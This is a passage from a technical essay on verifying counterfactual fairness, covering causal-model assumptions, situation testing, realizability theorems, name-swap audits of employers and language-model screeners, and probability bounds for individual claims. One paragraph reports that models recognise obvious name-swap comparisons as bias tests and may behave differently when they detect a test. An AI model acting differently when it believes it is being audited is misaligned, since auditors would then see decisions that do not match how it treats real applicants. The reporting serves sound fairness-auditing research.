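Papers that propose fair predictors usually report how fair they are, but these results don't necessarily mean that anyone has checked the counterfactuals. In the law school study, Kusner and colleagues state that they assume the Level 2 model is true. They fit it to the survey, use it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and then with a different race or sex, and compare the predictions. A predictor based on $K$ passes by construction, since the simulation changes a student's race but keeps her $K$.

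By the same procedure, the two ordinary predictors were unfair with respect to race but close to fair with respect to sex, because the fitted model contained only a weak link between sex and the features. In the equation for earlier grades, the term was 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and in the equation for entrance scores it was 1.1 for both. The comparison is also less demanding than the definition of counterfactual fairness, because it plots everyone's predictions together, and two distributions can match even when individuals' predictions differ between them.

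Such unfairness scores depend on the causal model, as the case of a college that adds ten points to every score from group 1 shows. If the analyst simulates counterfactuals from $X = U - 10A$, nobody's adjusted score changes with group, so the measured unfairness is zero. If instead each person has two independent error terms, one for each group, and each term is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points, the records look the same, but a change of group moves a person's adjusted score up or down by about 11 points on average.

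Such simulations can still reveal programming errors, show how well a method works with limited data, and show that a rule would be unfair if the assumed model were right. Kusner and colleagues say they aimed to see how the algorithm behaves when the truth is compatible with a synthetic model, and Silva repeats that the fairness measurements used simulated data. Scoring each predictor on counterfactuals from models that its designers did not use would be more informative.

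### Fairness under several models at once

In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Russell, Kusner and colleagues treat the causal model as provisional when they design a predictor. Experts may disagree about which arrows belong in the causal diagram, how to separate a hidden cause from noise, or which effects of race count as unfair. The researchers therefore look for one predictor that is nearly fair under every model on a list of candidates.

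Exact fairness under all of them is usually too much to ask. Let $f(x, a)$ be the prediction for someone with score $x$ in group $a$. If one model implies that group 1 loses 10 points and another that it loses 15, exact fairness requires

$$f(x, 1) = f(x + 10,\ 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x, 1) = f(x + 15,\ 0).$$

Members of group 0 who score 70 and 75 must then get the same prediction, as must those who score 75 and 80, and so on. A predictor that never rates a lower score above a higher one would have to ignore the score. Russell and colleagues conclude that, as the list of models grows, only constant predictions remain fair under all of them.

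They therefore allow a small gap $\epsilon$ between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. When a model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual, the gap must be at most $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. During training, the computer minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{\text{models}} \max\{0,\ |\text{gap}| - \epsilon\},$$

averaged over people, and the researchers choose the smallest $\lambda$ that achieves the required fairness. In the example, adding 12.5 points to scores from group 1 leaves a gap of 2.5 points under either model. A college that can't tell which model is right could reasonably settle for that.

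The compromise works because the two models nearly agree. Suppose the average scores are 70 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and someone adds a model that reverses the ranks. A member of group 1 who scored 40 would have scored 50 in group 0 under the ten-point model but 90 under the reversed one. With $\epsilon = 2.5$, the predictions for 50 and 90 in group 0 must both lie within 2.5 points of the prediction for her, so they can differ by at most 5, which makes the predictor nearly useless for choosing between applicants.

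The guarantee therefore depends on which models are on the list. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models and asked where that list would come from. The data can rule out some candidates, but not the reversed model if it predicts the same records. Excluding it requires a reason from outside the data, such as knowledge of how schools teach the two groups.

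### Comparing a complainant with real neighbours

Situation testing, a method with roots in discrimination law, compares a complainant with several similar people from her own group and several from the other group. If her own group's members fare worse, that suggests discrimination. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* selects the members of the other group differently. It uses a causal model to calculate what the complainant's features would have been in that group, then looks for real people in it with similar features.

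In its loan example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of \$35,000 and a balance of \$7,048. The model implies that as a man she would have had a salary of \$50,796 and a balance of \$13,852. The method finds the $k$ women closest to her actual record and the $k$ men closest to the modelled one, and subtracts the men's rejection rate from the women's:

$$\Delta p = p_{\text{women}} - p_{\text{men}}.$$

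A difference above a chosen threshold, here zero, counts as potential discrimination. The method also gives a confidence interval for the difference.

The researchers tried this on 5,000 simulated loan applicants and on the law school data, to which they applied their own admission rule. The table shows the share of each group that each of three methods flagged. The ranges are for neighbourhoods of 15 to 100 people, and the counterfactual fairness test uses only the modelled person.

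| Group examined | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual fairness | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women seeking loans | 3.2–6.3% | 22% | 16.8–23.1% |
| Non-white law applicants | 0.9–1.8% | 6.6% | 7.3–11.4% |
| Female law applicants | 0.8–2.7% | 0.6% | 0.8–3.1% |

A higher count is not necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows which law applicants would have fared differently. The gap between the first and third columns mostly reflects the decision to let features change with group. The gap is large for the women seeking loans and the non-white law applicants, and small for the female law applicants.

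Comparing neighbours adds information that a single modelled comparison misses. One simulated loan applicant and her modelled male counterpart received the same decision, so the rule passed the counterfactual fairness test in her case. But the rule had rejected half of the women near her and none of the men near the counterpart, a difference of 0.5 with an interval from 0.29 to 0.71. Her case was close to the borderline, and the single comparison did not show this difference in treatment around it.

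The interval allows for chance variation among neighbours but not for errors in the causal model, which determines which men are used for comparison. The method also assumes no hidden common causes, an assumption that *Counterfactual Situation Testing* describes as difficult to test. In the college example, the members of group 0 with the rejected applicant's modelled result would all have been accepted if that result was a pass and all rejected if it was a fail. The recorded decisions don't show which members she should be compared with.

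## What can be observed when only the decision-maker's information is changed

An attribute-swap test changes only the group on the rejected applicant's form. It doesn't require working out what her test result would have been in group 0, as every attempt so far to answer her question has. Part of the disagreement about verification comes from confusing a change to the file with a change to the person. Dawid's and Holland's objections apply to changing the person, but researchers who report testing a decision for counterfactual fairness have often changed only the file.

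### Changing an attribute for one mechanism

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which counterfactual distributions an experimenter could sample directly from actual cases, instead of deriving them from assumptions. They assume that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. A mechanism is the process that produces a variable, such as an exam producing a test result or an admissions officer making a decision. For example, an antidote might not restore a patient who has taken a drug to their original state, because they could have built up a tolerance in the meantime.

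An ordinary randomised experiment overwrites an attribute's natural value, and everything downstream responds to the new one. Raghavan and Bareinboim add a second operation, counterfactual randomisation, which keeps the natural value and changes only what one downstream mechanism receives. In their example, a program issues speeding tickets from video footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, because other drivers react to a red car. The auditors edit the pixels to make a blue car look red, so the program evaluates a red car moving at the speed of a blue one.

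Each edited clip is a real case that combines two worlds. The college's 46% figure also combined two worlds, because it applied group 0's admission rule to group 1's test results. An action that affects only one mechanism can leave an observation intact, so Shpitser and Pearl were too sweeping when they wrote in 2007 that no experimental setup could reproduce both an observation and an action that contradicts it.

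Changing only the decision-maker's information about an attribute requires something that carries all of that information to the decision-maker, as pixels do for colour. A name on a CV can do this if nothing else in the CV reveals the person's race.

Raghavan and Bareinboim also give a criterion for which queries an experimenter with every such power could sample. One lists everything that feeds into the query's outcomes, along with the attribute setting under which the query needs each item. The experimenter can sample the query if and only if no variable appears on the list under two different settings.

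If two departments read an applicant's name directly, an experimenter can show a man's name to one and a woman's name to the other. But if an agency first reads the name and writes a single summary for both departments, the experimenter can't give one department the summary the agency would write for a man and the other the summary it would write for a woman. Whether an experiment can answer a counterfactual question therefore depends on the causal diagram as well as on the wording of the question.

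### Two decisions about the same applicant

Raghavan and Bareinboim use the criterion to design a test for a college with two screening programs, one for admission and one for financial aid. Both programs read the same CV, in which only the name indicates race. The college wants an applicant from group 1 who clears the admissions screen but not the aid screen to have failed the aid screen with a group 0 name too. Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that an applicant clears the admissions screen and $\hat{Z} = 1$ that she clears the aid screen, with subscripts for the group that the name suggests. The measure of unfairness is

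$$\left|\,P(\hat{Y}_1 = 1,\ \hat{Z}_1 = 0) - P(\hat{Y}_1 = 1,\ \hat{Z}_0 = 0)\,\right|.$$

The second term combines two names, so an experiment that puts one name on each CV can't estimate it. The college can estimate it by sending the same CV to the admissions program under a group 1 name and to the aid program under a group 0 name. This meets the criterion because each program makes only one decision.

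To see what single-name tests can miss, suppose half the applicants study science and half study arts. With group 1 names, the programs admit the scientists but refuse them aid, and reject the arts applicants but grant them aid. With group 0 names, the outcomes for the two subjects are swapped. The numbers of admissions, aid refusals and admissions without aid are therefore the same for both groups of names. But every scientist from group 1 who is admitted without aid would have cleared the aid screen under a group 0 name, so the measure above is 0.5.

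In their simulation, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained 1,000 classifiers to keep the single-name measures low, and nearly half still exceeded a limit of 5% on the two-name measure. Classifiers trained on the two-name measure nearly always met the limit. Observing a counterfactual quantity can therefore improve a decision rule, at least when the name is the only sign of race. The proportions depend on the simulated data, so they don't show how often real colleges would exceed the limit.

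### Why the applicant's question fails the criterion

For the rejected applicant, the causal diagram has an arrow from group to test result and another from test result to decision. If the college also looked at group directly, there would be a third arrow from group to decision. Her query is

$$P(\hat{Y}_0 = 1 \mid A = 1,\ X = 0).$$

The condition $X = 0$ refers to the result she got as a member of group 1. The decision $\hat{Y}_0$ depends on $X_0$, the result she would have got as a member of group 0. The distribution therefore involves her test result under both group memberships. She can take the test under only one of them, so even an experimenter who could assign groups at birth couldn't sample this distribution.

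If group had no effect on the features, $X_0$ and $X$ would be the same, and the query would pass. An experimenter could then test counterfactual fairness directly, but it would concern only how the decision-maker reacts to the group label. The table compares three questions about members of group 1 who failed the test.

| Question | Needed under two settings | Can an experimenter sample it? |
|---|---|---|
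| How many would the college accept if their forms said group 0? | nothing | yes |
| How many would it accept if they had been in group 0 all along? | test result | no |
| How many would a given officer accept under one label and reject under the other? | decision | no |

The auditor can answer the first question by relabelling some files at random and comparing acceptance rates. The third is harder because an officer who has read a file with one label can't read it afresh with the other. This is Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, which Raghavan and Bareinboim derive as a special case of their premise. So nobody can observe a human officer's decisions about the same applicant under both labels, even if only her file changes.

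Raghavan and Bareinboim present their result as an answer to critics who call counterfactuals untestable, and they quote Dawid as one of those who thought nobody could ever observe one. Their answer is good for the first question in the table. For the other two, the criterion supports Dawid's claim that the counterfactual cannot be observed, but not necessarily his doubts about the question. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a causal model can specify a counterfactual that no available experiment can measure.

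### No other experiment would settle it either

Raghavan and Bareinboim show in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* that no combination of other experiments can determine the applicant's probability indirectly, even though researchers can often calculate quantities they haven't sampled. They assume that the researcher knows the causal diagram and can use surveys, randomised experiments and separate changes to what each mechanism receives. They prove that such data identify a counterfactual only if the researcher could, at least in principle, have sampled it.

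At lower levels of Pearl's hierarchy, researchers with the right diagram can infer the effect of an intervention from survey data. They can also use ordinary experiments to infer some counterfactuals that would otherwise require changing what a single mechanism receives. No diagram allows the last step up, to quantities that fail the criterion.

This is because a derivation can only split a distribution into factors, multiply factors together and sum over variables. Deriving a quantity that fails the criterion requires at least one factor in which conflicting settings appear together, and these operations cannot create one from data that lack it. In the college example, changing the label on a form, assigning groups at birth and recording everyone's natural group first would therefore each produce the same results under the aligned model as under the reversed model.

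Raghavan and Bareinboim give $P(Y_x \mid x', y')$ as an example of a quantity that experiments cannot measure directly, where $x'$ and $y'$ are what happened and $x$ is the alternative. The applicant's probability of passing in group 0, given that she failed in group 1, has this form. Experiments can still narrow its range, and they derive tighter bounds.

The theorem doesn't apply when researchers make further assumptions about the equations, such as linearity or monotonicity. It also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, which excludes cases such as pass rates of 100% and 0%. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) applies the distinction to five things a medical researcher might want to know. Four are results of feasible trials. The fifth is the probability that physical activity is both necessary and sufficient for diabetes,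 which no trial can measure. Researchers can only assume a value for it, and the monotonicity assumption sets it to zero.

### Name swaps with human employers

Field experiments on hiring changed only the information employers saw, long before anyone stated the counterfactual fairness criterion. Researchers send real employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names, so the name is unrelated to the rest of the file. They treat the employer's perception of race as the cause, as Greiner and Rubin recommend.

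*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two of the best-known experiments. In the first, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. In the second, published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points across about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies.

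Random assignment makes these averages credible, but it doesn't show which applications the name affected. If 1,000 applications with Black names have a callback rate of 6.5%, 935 get no callback. With White names, 97 of the same 1,000 would have got one. A White name would therefore have changed the outcome for at least 32 of the 935, and for as many as 97 if all 65 successful applications would have failed under a White name. The experiment can't show where between 32 and 97 the true number lies.

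### Conclusions about a single employer

An average gap also doesn't show which employers discriminate. A gap of three points could mean that every employer slightly favours White names, or that a few strongly favour them and the rest treat everyone alike. Kline and Walters address this problem in *Audits as Evidence* (2019) using experiments in which each job received several applications.

They suppose that each job has its own callback probabilities, $p_W$ for White names and $p_B$ for Black names, and that decisions on separate applications are independent given those probabilities. They describe this assumption as testable and report that the data support it. The number of applications per job determines what a researcher can learn about how the probabilities vary. For example, the average squared gap is

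$$E\left[(p_W - p_B)^2\right] = E[p_W^2] - 2E[p_W p_B] + E[p_B^2].$$

If $p_W$ and $p_B$ are a job's callback probabilities for White and Black applications, the average squared gap between them is $E[p_W^2] - 2E[p_W p_B] + E[p_B^2]$. With two White applications per job, the share of jobs that call back both estimates $E[p_W^2]$, and two Black applications do the same for $E[p_B^2]$. One application of each kind would estimate only $E[p_W p_B]$, the expectation in the middle term. If every job has a gap of three percentage points, the average squared gap is 0.0009. If a tenth of jobs have a gap of 30 points and the others have none, the average gap is still three points, but the average squared gap is 0.009, ten times as large.

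Once researchers know roughly how callback probabilities vary between employers, they can draw conclusions about one employer from its own decisions. Suppose 80% of employers have a 10% chance of calling back any applicant, while the other 20% have a 40% chance of calling back a White applicant and a 10% chance of calling back a Black one. If an employer calls back both of two White applicants and neither of two Black ones, the probability that it discriminates rises from 20% to 80%, because a discriminating employer is 16 times as likely to produce that result. If it had called back all of four White applicants and none of four Black ones, the probability would be above 98%.

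Kline and Walters apply their methods to three experiments, one of which sent eight applications to each job. In all three, they find that discrimination varies greatly between jobs. For Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, which sent four applications to each job, Kline and Walters estimate that at least half of the jobs that called back one, two or three applicants were discriminating by race.

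This is about as close as a field experiment comes to a verdict on an individual, but the individual is the employer, not the applicant. In the example, the employers who discriminate reject 90% of Black applicants. Between 33% and 44% of those rejected would not have been rejected with a White name, depending on how the decisions under the two names are correlated. An applicant rejected by such an employer therefore has good evidence of discrimination in the hiring process, but more likely than not would have been rejected even with a White name.

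### Running a program twice on the same file

An auditor can run a program on the same applicant's file twice, once with the group label set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and see both decisions. If the operator restores the program to the same state before the second run, nothing carries over from the first, and Raghavan and Bareinboim's premise no longer holds for the decision. If the program also involves no randomness, the auditor has observed how changing the label affects this applicant's decision, without needing a stand-in or an average.

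Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019) that software can make discrimination much easier to detect because, with suitable rules on record-keeping and access, investigators can examine the whole decision process, which they can't do with a person's judgement. The same researchers add in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020) that people who build a program must be far more specific than human decision-makers usually are.

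*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes the legal problem as one of attribution, since a gap between groups may come from the screening rule or from somewhere else. It doesn't treat software as objective by nature, and it stresses the choices people make when building a program, including the outcome it predicts, the information it may use and the data it learns from. An attribute-swap test checks how the finished rule responds to the attribute. It would not reveal, for example, that the builders had trained the program to predict a biased manager's ratings.

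In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is used by virtually all of the 500 largest American companies, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues mention the case in an audit of 14 language models published that month. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real job adverts. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone screening. The table shows the results for three of the models.

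| Model | Pairs with different answers | Share of all pairs | Gap in callback rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 1,396 | 5.8% | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 3,643 | 15.2% | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 547 | 2.3% | 0.67 points in favour of Black names |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that clearly favoured White names. The later models either favoured Black names or showed no clear gap. The first two columns of figures matter more for individual judgements. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap in callback rates reflects only the difference of 510 pairs, although the two candidates got different answers in 1,396. Four of the later models had no detectable gap, yet each still gave the two candidates different answers in at least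 547 pairs.

These are the offsetting gains and losses that Loftus and colleagues worried about, which researchers could not count in the field experiments on human employers. But Gao and colleagues attributed every changed answer to the name. They set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero and treated its answers as deterministic. If a model sometimes changes its answer when nothing in the file has changed, some of the 1,396 differences were not caused by the names.

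When a program ranks applicants instead of judging them one at a time, the test must also hold the other applicants' files fixed. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports a test of nine altered versions of candidates' files. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten, below the 5% limit for a pass. But most candidates were never near the top ten, so a system can pass such a test even when the changes affect a fair number of those who were in it. Roughly 8% to 16% of the candidates in the top ten dropped out when their files changed.

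### Random variation between runs

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a medical AI system makes different decisions about the same case. They ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times without changing anything, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. In one case with signs of a heart attack, the system recommended intensive care in one run and not in another. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

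Setting a model's temperature to zero makes its answers more consistent, but they can still vary. At that setting, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own machines gave consistent answers over five runs, but the answers from a model they reached over the internet still varied. One known cause is rounding, because a computer can get slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order can depend on which other requests it is processing at the time.

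Bellibatlu and colleagues also derive what this variation does to an attribute-swap test. Suppose the program accepts a file with probability $p$ under one name and $p'$ under the other. The chance that one run under each name gives different decisions is

$$p(1-p') + p'(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,2p(1-p) + 2p'(1-p')\,\right] + (p-p')^2.$$

The terms in square brackets are the chances that two runs under the same name disagree. Changing the name adds only the square of its effect on the chance of acceptance. If the program accepts the applicant's file 40% of the time with a group 1 name and 60% of the time with a group 0 name, two runs disagree 48% of the time under the same name and 52% of the time under different names. A large effect on her chance of acceptance, 20 percentage points, therefore raises the rate of changed decisions by only 4 percentage points.

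A low rate of change above the baseline is therefore poor evidence that the name doesn't matter. Counting the changes in each direction over many files is more informative, but opposite effects can cancel out. For one applicant, the auditor can run her file many times, because a program can be reset between runs, unlike a patient with recurring headaches between episodes. A hundred runs under each name would give each acceptance rate to within about ten percentage points, and more runs would narrow that margin.

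Repeated runs verify the narrower, file-only version of counterfactual fairness for this applicant, since the definition compares distributions of decisions. They don't show whether she, having been rejected, would have been accepted under the other name. If the acceptance rate is 40% under her own name and 60% under the other, the probability that she would have been accepted could be anything from 1/3 to 1, the same range as for the college's test. An employer who uses a language model at its ordinary settings may be in a case with separate noise in each world, a kind of case Silva saw no use for. An operator who controls the random numbers can get a single answer by replaying the original run with only the name changed, but an outside auditor usually can't.

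Some published rates of changed decisions are hard to interpret because decisions can also change at random. In *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, changing demographic cues in résumés altered 9.1% of Claude 4's decisions and 37% of those of LLaMA-1B, a very small model. LLaMA-1B accepted about half of the résumés. A program that decided by coin toss would also accept half, and would change its decision 50% of the time whatever the cue.

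Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, did include a baseline. They had four language models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés under names that suggested eight combinations of race and sex, and ran every version twice. They counted a change in a summary's tone as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between two runs with the same name. Changing the name had a large effect mostly in cases where the tone also varied greatly with the name held fixed. These made up 72% to 88% of the cases with a large name effect, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the two kinds of variation were unrelated.

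In a second step, two of the same four models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, scored the candidates. Average scores differed between groups when the models read whole résumés. When they read only the evaluative sentence of each summary, GPT-4o-mini's scores showed no detectable difference between groups, but its decisions on the same candidate under two different names disagreed 8.8% of the time, up from 5.6% with whole résumés. Nghiem and colleagues call this a violation of counterfactual fairness, because changing only the name changes the score. That is true on the file-only reading if the decisions disagree more often than they would if the same name were scored twice. The causal definition concerns the file the candidate would have had as a member of the other group, which may differ in more than the name.

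The most recent models seem to react less to names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five of them about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference between groups in any of their 36 planned tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points on a base of 56%, well within chance variation. When the models ranked candidates, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. They acknowledge that they could have missed smaller effects, especially in lending and medicine.

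One of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests shows why the rest of the file must stay fixed. With reworded instructions, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But the two groups' names had appeared on different applications, and the difference fell to 0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on comparable applications.

They also found that when the models were asked in their own words what an obvious name comparison was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The figure was 2% for disguised comparisons, in which the candidates' qualifications also varied. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the auditor has accurately observed two decisions, but they may not match what the model would do with a real applicant.

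### The file she would have had

Even for software, someone must decide what to change in the file. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely signals only one attribute, and Vohra and Ravikiran concede that they can't separate the racial associations of names from those of social class. Changing the name may also leave other signs of race in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews evidence that models make racist decisions on the basis of dialect alone, and that the prose of a résumé can reveal who wrote it even without the identifying details. A program that infers the applicant's race from her prose might give the same decision under both names, so swapping them would not reveal its bias.

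Suppose the auditor solves this problem and can relabel files perfectly. For a program that reads nothing but the file, the applicant's original question then splits into two parts:

$$P(\hat{Y}_0 = 1 \mid A = 1, X = x) = \sum_{x'} P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid \text{file } x',\ \text{group } 0)\; P(X_0 = x' \mid A = 1, X = x).$$

The first factor is the program's acceptance rate for a given file, which the auditor can observe for any file, including those no applicant has submitted. The second factor is the probability that file $x'$ is the one the applicant would have had in group 0. By Raghavan and Bareinboim's theorem, the auditor cannot determine this kind of quantity. For the college, the first factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the uncertainty about her probability comes entirely from the second factor, and full access to the program does not reduce it.

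Some tools fill in the second factor by assumption. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes software that neutralises the parts of a candidate's record that stand in for a protected attribute, scores the record again and reports the difference as the bias in that decision. On the Adult census data, the average bias was 7.5 points in favour of the privileged group and 8 points against the disadvantaged group. Barach calls the individual figures faithful because they add up to the known gap between the groups. But if the women's figures were swapped among themselves, their average would stay the same, so matching the group gap doesn't show that any individual figure is right. The program's response to the neutralised record can be observed, but it is an assumption that this record resembles the one the candidate would otherwise have had.

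Occasionally, an auditor can tell what would have happened to an applicant in the other group without knowing everything her file would have contained. Suppose a program rejects everyone under 17, whatever their test result, and a rejected applicant is 16. Her group did not affect her date of birth, and she would have applied at the same time in either group, so she would still have been 16. The auditor can hold her age fixed, run the program on every possible test result, and see that it always rejects her. She would therefore have been rejected in group 0 as well, however she had done on the test.

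## How closely data can bound the answer for one person

The 16-year-old's case was easy because the program would have rejected every file she could have had. The case of the applicant who failed the college's test is harder because a pass would have got her in. But the pass rates limit how many people with her record could have passed.

### The range for a rejected applicant

Of every 1,000 members of group 1, 400 passed and 600 failed. If there is no confounding, 600 of the 1,000 would have passed in group 0. At most 400 of those 600 are people who passed in group 1, so at least 200 are people who failed. It is also possible that all 600 are people who failed. The chance that the applicant, who failed, would have passed in group 0 is therefore between 200/600 and 600/600, or between 1/3 and 1.

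The same counting works for any pass rates. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the pass rates in group 0 and group 1. The share of group 1 that failed but would have passed in group 0 is at least $p_0 - p_1$, because people who passed anyway can account for at most $p_1$ of the passes in group 0. The share can't be negative, and it can't exceed either $p_0$ or $1 - p_1$, the share that failed. Dividing by $1 - p_1$ gives the bounds:

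$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{p_0 - p_1}{1 - p_1}\right\} \;\le\; P(X_0 = 1 \mid A = 1, X = 0) \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p_0}{1 - p_1}\right\}.$$

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derived this formula for causes and effects in general. It treats the share of people with each pair of potential outcomes as an unknown, writes the data as linear equations in those unknowns, and finds the smallest and largest answers that satisfy the equations. These bounds are sharp, which means nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. For the college, the aligned model gives the lower bound and the reversed model gives the upper bound.

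| Pass rate in group 0 | Pass rate in group 1 | Chance that a rejected member of group 1 would have passed in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1/3 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 1 |
| 10% | 5% | about 0.05 to 0.11 |
| 100% | any rate below 100% | exactly 1 |

With pass rates of $p_0 = 10\%$ and $p_1 = 5\%$, group 0 passes twice as often, yet between 89% and 95% of the rejected members of group 1 would also have failed in group 0. The range is narrow because few people in either group pass. In general, its width is the smallest of $p_0$, $1 - p_0$, $p_1$ and $1 - p_1$, divided by $1 - p_1$, so pass rates near 50% give wide ranges.

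Even an exact probability may not settle one person's case. If 60% of group 0 and nobody in group 1 passed, the formula would give 60%, but the applicant could belong to either the 60% or the other 40%. The data determine the verdict on her only if everyone in group 0 passes or nobody does.

### Why unfairness is easier to show than fairness

If group 0 has the higher pass rate, the lower bound is above zero, so some rejected members of group 1 would have passed in group 0. If group 1 has the higher rate, then by the same argument at least $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of its members who passed would have failed in group 0. Without confounding, unequal rates therefore prove that the college's rule violates counterfactual fairness, but they don't show which people it affected.

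Equal pass rates don't prove that group membership affects nobody's result. A pass rate of 50% in both groups is consistent with a model in which membership affects nobody's result and with one in which it affects everybody's.

Equal pass rates can still show that a rule is nearly fair to some people. If only 2% of each group pass, at most about 2% of the members of group 1 who failed would have passed in group 0. But every member of group 1 who passed might have failed in group 0, so the same data provide almost no information about whether the rule was fair to them.

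Sampling error adds to the asymmetry, because a finite sample can show that two rates differ but not that they are exactly equal. With 1,000 applicants per group and observed rates of 60% and 40%, the estimated lower bound of 1/3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 39%.

A more detailed test result widens the range for one person. Suppose the college looks at the applicant's exact score, which she shares with 99 other members of group 1. Of the 1,000 people in her group, 400 would have failed in group 0. All 100 people with her score could be among those 400, or none of them could, so the range for her score is 0 to 1. The same is true of any result that at most 400 of the 1,000 share. The lower bound of 1/3 still applies to the 600 rejected people taken together, so the data prove that the rule is unfair to some of them, but cannot show which scores those people have.

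### The civil standard of proof

In a civil court, a claimant usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above one half. The range from 1/3 to 1 includes values above and below that threshold. A court would find against the applicant if it accepted the aligned model and for her if it accepted the reversed model.

Tian and Pearl connect their bounds with a rule that courts have often used in cases about harmful exposures. The relative risk is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, and the rule holds a defendant responsible if this exceeds 2. Without confounding, the probability that the exposure made the difference is at least

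$$1 - \frac{1}{\text{relative risk}}.$$

A relative risk above 2 therefore guarantees a probability above one half. For the college, the harm is failing the test, and the relative risk is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which again gives a lower bound of 1/3. If 40% of group 1 pass, the pass rate in group 0 would have to exceed 70% for the rates alone to prove the applicant's case.

Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably made no difference. The college would need an upper bound below one half to show that. Pass rates of 10% and 5%, for example, would give an upper bound of about 11%.

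Applying the standard case by case can also produce odd results across the group. With pass rates of 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, all 600 rejected members of group 1 would lose if the pass rates were their only evidence, although at least 200 of them would have passed in group 0. If the rate in group 0 were 80%, the lower bound would be 2/3 and all 600 would win, although 200 of them would have failed in group 0 too under a model in which group 1 membership never helps anyone. A court could avoid both results by awarding each claimant damages in proportion to the probability that they would have passed in group 0, but it would still have to choose that probability from the range the data allow.

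### When the groups differ in other ways

The formula assumes no confounding. Tian and Pearl show that without this assumption, records of groups and results are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for the applicant, whatever the pass rates.

An experiment can help, sometimes a great deal. In an example from Tian and Pearl, Mr A dies after choosing to take a drug, and his family might blame the manufacturer. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it. The manufacturer could argue that the drug caused only an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. But outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who avoided it.

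According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and 28 of those who avoided it did die. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, which means that, apart from sampling error, the drug certainly killed Mr A. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they made up the numbers, but the example shows that combining trial and observational data can answer a question that neither can answer alone. This approach can't be used for race or sex because nobody can run the trial.

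Analysts can sometimes adjust for a recorded common cause instead. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes start the year with weak or strong students. Judged by these equal rates, the system might be fair to everyone. But a school's location affects both the level of its classes and the firing decisions:

| School's neighbourhood | Share of all weak classes | Teachers fired with a weak class | Teachers fired with a strong class |
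|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| High-income | 20% | 25% | 6.75% |

Suppose there is no confounding within each kind of neighbourhood. Of 10,000 teachers with weak classes, the system fires 80 in low-income areas and 500 in high-income areas. If the same 10,000 teachers had taught strong classes, it would have fired 160 in low-income areas and 135 in high-income areas. The total falls from 580 to 295, so at least 285 of the 580 fired teachers, or 49%, would have kept their jobs with strong classes.

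Counting high-income and low-income areas separately gives a better bound. At least 365 of the 500 teachers fired in high-income areas would have kept their jobs, which is 63% of all those fired. In the single total, some of these cases were offset by additional teachers in low-income areas who would have lost their jobs. A teacher fired in a high-income area would have a strong case under the civil standard, because the probability that they would have kept their job is at least 73%. For a teacher fired in a low-income area, that probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

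### Narrowing the range with recorded traits

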